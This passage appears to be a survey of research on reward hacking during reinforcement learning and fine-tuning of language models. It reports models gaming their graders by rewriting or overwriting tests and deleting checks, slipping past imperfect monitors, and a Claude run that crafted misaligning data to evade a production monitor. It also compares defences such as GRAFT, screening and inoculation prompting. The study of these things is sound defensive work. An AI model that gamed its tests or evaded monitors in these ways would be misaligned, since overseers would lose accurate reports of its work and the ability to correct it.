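*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tested blind spots by building monitors that always miss certain exploits. Its smallest experiments used reinforcement learning to train SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on six toy tasks. In one, the model answers simple questions about objects, such as what colour a banana is. On colour questions, it earns a small bonus for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags all of these except "indeed".

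Without a monitor, the model learned to use both "indeed" and "actually". When the researchers penalized flagged answers, it consistently used "indeed". Results were similar on the other tasks, where the hidden exploits included copying a list with added commas instead of sorting it. Whether the researchers penalized flagged answers or filtered them out, the models still exploited the reward, almost always in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Before training, these hidden exploits had appeared in only 0.2% to 6.4% of outputs.

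A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on the Countdown-Code number game, after fine-tuning it on traces that included some exploits. The monitor flagged every trace in which the model rewrote the test to accept anything, and no others. With a penalty for flagged traces, the model stopped rewriting the test this way. Instead, the share of traces in which it deleted the check that each number is used exactly once rose from 1.6% before reinforcement learning to about 26%. Larger and smaller penalties gave much the same result. A team that could see only the rewards and the monitor's flags would have chosen this model over those trained with the other standard methods.

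The researchers deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail in this way, so the experiments show that a blind spot can redirect a model to a hidden exploit, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Learning the exploit in removable parameters

The same work proposes GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which uses the monitor to decide where in the model an exploit is learned. It freezes the original model and adds two small groups of neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer. Training then works as follows:

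1. The model writes traces with both adapters switched on, and the verifier rewards them as usual.
2. Unflagged traces update both adapters.
3. Flagged traces update only the forget adapter.
4. Some extra training uses the retain adapter alone, usually on problems that have no exploit.
5. After training, the team deletes the forget adapter.

If *U*, *F* and *A* are the unflagged traces, the flagged traces and the extra traces from step 4, the gradients are, up to a common scale,

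$$g_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{y\in U\cup A}\nabla_{\text{retain}}\,\ell(y), \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{y\in U}\nabla_{\text{forget}}\,\ell(y) + 2\sum_{y\in F}\nabla_{\text{forget}}\,\ell(y)$$

The factor of 2 makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't get, so training reinforces flagged exploits as strongly as hidden ones. Without this factor, the model would learn flagged exploits more slowly, and the monitor would indirectly act as a penalty that pushes the model toward hidden exploits.

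In Countdown-Code, the model rewrote the test on up to 38% of traces while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the rate for all exploits was 1.6%, down from 4.7% before training, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When every trace updated both adapters, deleting one still left exploits on about 22% of traces, so the low exploit rate depended on the routing.

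This also removes exploits that the monitor never flags, which is harder to explain because those exploits update the retain adapter too. The researchers suggest three reasons. A model that already earns the full reward with a flagged exploit gains nothing by finding an unflagged one, which fits what happened in Countdown-Code. The forget adapter may also make unflagged exploits likely, leaving the retain adapter little to learn from them. Or an update from an unflagged exploit may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter already has. The researchers found only limited evidence for the last two.

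GRAFT needs a monitor that catches a substantial share of the exploits a model uses. In a toy addition task, the monitor flagged the most common exploit word and missed the rarer ones. When the researchers reversed this, so that the monitor flagged the rarer words and missed the common one, the model trained with GRAFT used exploits about 60% of the time. GRAFT also failed to teach one version of the sorting task because the model produced only exploits, leaving no honest solutions to learn from.

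### Fine-tuning with a fifth of the exploits labelled

A further test is closer to self-training, because the researchers fine-tuned a model, Qwen3-32B, on a fixed set of traces. Frontier models had written these traces for coding tasks with exploitable graders, and half of them contained exploits. The researchers labelled a random 20% of the exploiting traces, or 10% of the data, and trained on the whole set with GRAFT. If they had deleted the labelled traces instead, 44% of the remaining traces would still have contained exploits.

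They then tried the model on 99 new tasks, with a prompt telling it to look for exploits. The model trained with GRAFT used none. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest traces both had exploit rates of about 30%, and a model trained with both adapters but no routing had a rate of about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved tasks correctly at the same rate as the model trained only on honest traces. The researchers point out that a model that won't exploit a task when told to is failing to follow instructions, so this result measures how thoroughly the method suppressed the behaviour rather than how useful the model is.

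Without that prompt, the differences were unclear. Almost every method kept exploits below about 5% of tasks. The two exceptions were training on everything and deleting only the labelled traces. The model trained without routing solved more tasks honestly than the one trained with GRAFT. Each method had only one training run. The random labels imitate a monitor that misses exploits at random, and whether GRAFT can overcome a blind spot in fine-tuning data is still untested.

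In reinforcement learning on the toy tasks, the researchers made the monitor miss exploits at random, lowering its recall on those it could detect from 100% to as little as 10%. GRAFT led to fewer exploits than a penalty at every recall level, but often to worse performance on the task.

### Penalizing exploits or leaving them out

*Steering RL Training* compared several standard remedies in a setting without a built-in blind spot. It trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, and a model could pass by writing its own version of that function. Before training, the model tried this 0.09% of the time. In every run without a remedy, the model discovered the exploit within about 100 steps, and the trained models used it on 79% of test problems.

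The benchmark compared penalizing flagged traces with *screening*, which leaves them out of the update. Screening is more like filtering a fine-tuning set than the penalty is. When the monitor made no errors, both methods worked well, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

Screening still left exploits on 0.9% of problems, while the penalty left roughly none. The monitor counted a trace as an exploit only if its program failed the real tests, so a model could overwrite the evaluator, also solve the problem, and keep its reward. These traces stayed in training, and attempts to overwrite the evaluator became more common. This result depends partly on how the monitor defined an exploit, since counting any tampering as an exploit would have removed these traces.

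The benchmark then flipped some of the monitor's verdicts at random. With 90% accuracy, one of the penalty runs still learned the exploit, and the average rate over three runs was 15%. The rewards explain why. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting 0.5, while a flagged exploit lost the 3 points. An exploit that escaped detection one time in ten therefore earned, on average,

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

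while a wrong honest answer earned 0.5. Ignoring false alarms, the exploit pays better than an honest attempt on any problem where honest attempts succeed less than 10% of the time, which is the same threshold as in the odds model. Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower the exploit's average to −0.1, but would also punish good solutions more heavily whenever the monitor flagged them by mistake.

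Accuracy alone poorly predicted how well a monitor protected against exploits. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, was right only 80% of the time during training with a penalty, yet those runs ended with no exploits. The probe may have detected early signs of an exploit that the randomly degraded monitor missed. A language model judge was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of exploits. Using the judge to apply a penalty gave some protection, but when it was used for screening, the model learned the exploit in two of three runs.

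Screening often failed because the monitor removed too many good traces. If it removes most of a batch, the few exploits it misses can make up most of what remains. In one run with the judge, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was wrong more often than right. The judge then screened out nearly everything, and almost all the traces that got through were exploits. The model may have learned to take advantage of the judge's errors on long answers, though one run can't establish this. Coding accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening, but across all monitors, four screening runs ended with exploit rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run.

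### Asking for the exploit during training

*Inoculation prompting* doesn't require a team to detect individual exploits. The team adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the exploit, such as telling the model to rewrite the test, and removes the instruction after training. Because the prompt asks for the exploit, the model already gives it a fairly high probability and has less to learn from it. Ideally, whatever the model does learn applies only when somebody asks for an exploit. GRAFT's forget adapter may work similarly, except that the model learns the adapter during training.

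In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave only partial protection. Some runs rarely used the exploit without the instruction, while others used it almost every time. The wording that protected best described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced coding accuracy the most.

Inoculation also reduced exploits in Countdown-Code without eliminating them. When the researchers changed the game so that exploits worked on only half of the prompts, inoculation did as well as GRAFT. The model could keep learning to play honestly on the other half. For self-training, this suggests that inoculation is most likely to work when many of the problems have no exploit. The team must also know enough about the exploit to ask the model for it.

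### Honest solutions to a dishonest prompt

In a 2025 experiment, researchers did nearly the opposite. They asked for exploits while generating the traces, kept only the honest traces, and removed the request before training.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to treat the wrong test as a special case. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and the model did so 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and selected honest ones. A language model judge then removed exploits that this selection had missed, and the researchers found two or three more by hand. This left 146 traces.

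Training on these traces with the original system prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of special-casing on new problems of the same type, while training without the prompt raised it above the untrained model's rate. The researchers repeated the comparison with other models, using traces from GPT-4o-mini. Training without the prompt raised the rate for GPT-4o but lowered it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often used the exploit before training. Still, every model had a higher rate after training without the prompt than after training with it.

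The code did not exploit the tests, but some of the reasoning before it was suspect. The model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it noticed a test that gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding a condition to satisfy that test, and then wrote a correct program. In a random sample of ten traces, the researchers judged two to be suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

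In terms of the earlier formula for ReST-EM, the training target for a problem *x* was

$$q(y \mid x) \propto r^*(x,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

where *c* is the instruction that encouraged exploits and *r*\* is 1 for an honest solution. The filter controls only *r*\*. In every other respect, the model learns to respond to an ordinary problem as if somebody had encouraged it to cheat.

This would also explain why the effect depended on the model. Training on data that mentions the tests in 50% of traces would make a model that normally mentions them in 20% think about them more often, while a model that already mentions them in 80% would learn to think about them less.

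### Objections to the experiment

One objection from commenters on the experiment was that the data might not have been completely clean, because a language model had done most of the checking. This is less likely because the dataset was small enough that the researchers could read much of it. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed to recognize an exploit.

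A second objection was that filtering tends to remove problems where exploits come naturally. On the problems that remain, thinking about an exploit without using it might be the most exploit-minded thing a model can do. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this selection bias but doesn't remove it, because if the model exploits a problem 90% of the time, there is still a 35% chance that none of the ten solutions is honest.

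Another commenter criticized the claim that training on honest traces without the prompt asking for exploits produced nearly as much hacking as training normally on exploits alone. The normal training kept that prompt, which is inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting tends to suppress exploits, so the comparison makes the honest traces look more harmful than they were.

The most useful missing test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If the effect disappeared, the reasoning would be the cause, but if it remained, the cause could be *subliminal learning*. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a model learned to prefer owls from number sequences written by a model that preferred them. They found it only when the two models shared a base model. The honest-trace paper therefore presents its results on other models as evidence that its effect was not purely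 subliminal. That argument is weaker now because *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that attitudes, such as a liking for New York City, can pass between model families through normal-looking text.

The experiment covers one type of coding problem, and the researchers who ran it don't think this mechanism is why frontier models cheat today. But ordinary pipelines can create the same mismatch between the prompt used to generate traces and the prompt used in training. For example, STaR's rationalization step leaves its hint out of the training data. Training on only the honest coding traces in HACKTRACE, without the prompt that encouraged shortcuts, would repeat the experiment on a much larger scale.

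### Examples that look harmless one at a time

Training data can also cause harm without any bad reasoning or change of prompt. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as keeping research data so that others can reproduce a result. They then asked the models about related situations where the same advice would be wrong, such as what an app should do with its users' personal data. The share of harmful answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

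Scores on general safety tests hardly changed. Mixing in up to four times as much general safety data didn't reliably help, but adding good examples from the affected setting did. The researchers designed the two settings to resemble each other, so the size of the effect in ordinary data is uncertain. Similarly, editing a test file is legitimate when the task is to repair a faulty test, but a model trained on many traces of such repairs might start editing tests when its own program fails.

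In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write fine-tuning data intended to misalign a small research model without being flagged by a monitor like those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play. This shows what inspection can miss under deliberate attack, but not what it usually misses in self-training, where nobody normally writes traces to defeat the filter.

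### What correct labels can guarantee

Noisy-label methods assume that training on correct labels would give the intended model. This is often nearly true for exploits. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with Countdown-Code, removing every exploit from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero. In the test with Qwen3-32B, a model trained only on honest traces was no more likely to use exploits on request than the untrained model. In both cases, the honest traces came from models that nobody had encouraged to cheat.

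Training on the honest solutions to a dishonest prompt made some models cheat more, even though every verdict was right and every program was an acceptable target. A verdict covers only one property of a trace, but fine-tuning trains the model on the whole trace, including the options considered and rejected along the way. A stricter filter could remove traces that discuss cheating, but no fixed label can predict whether a trace will do harm. The same traces made GPT-4o cheat more and GPT-4.1 cheat less, and the effect also depends on the prompt that comes with the trace.

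Gradient fingerprints take account of the model, but someone would still have to decide which changes to its parameters are harmful, and that could change after each round. A simpler precaution is to save the prompt that produced each trace and train with that prompt. Bakman and colleagues recommend testing a model's behaviour after training because the data alone can't reliably predict it. In self-training, the test has to include problems on which an exploit would work. It also can't rely on the monitor that filtered the data, because it would miss the same exploits the filter missed.
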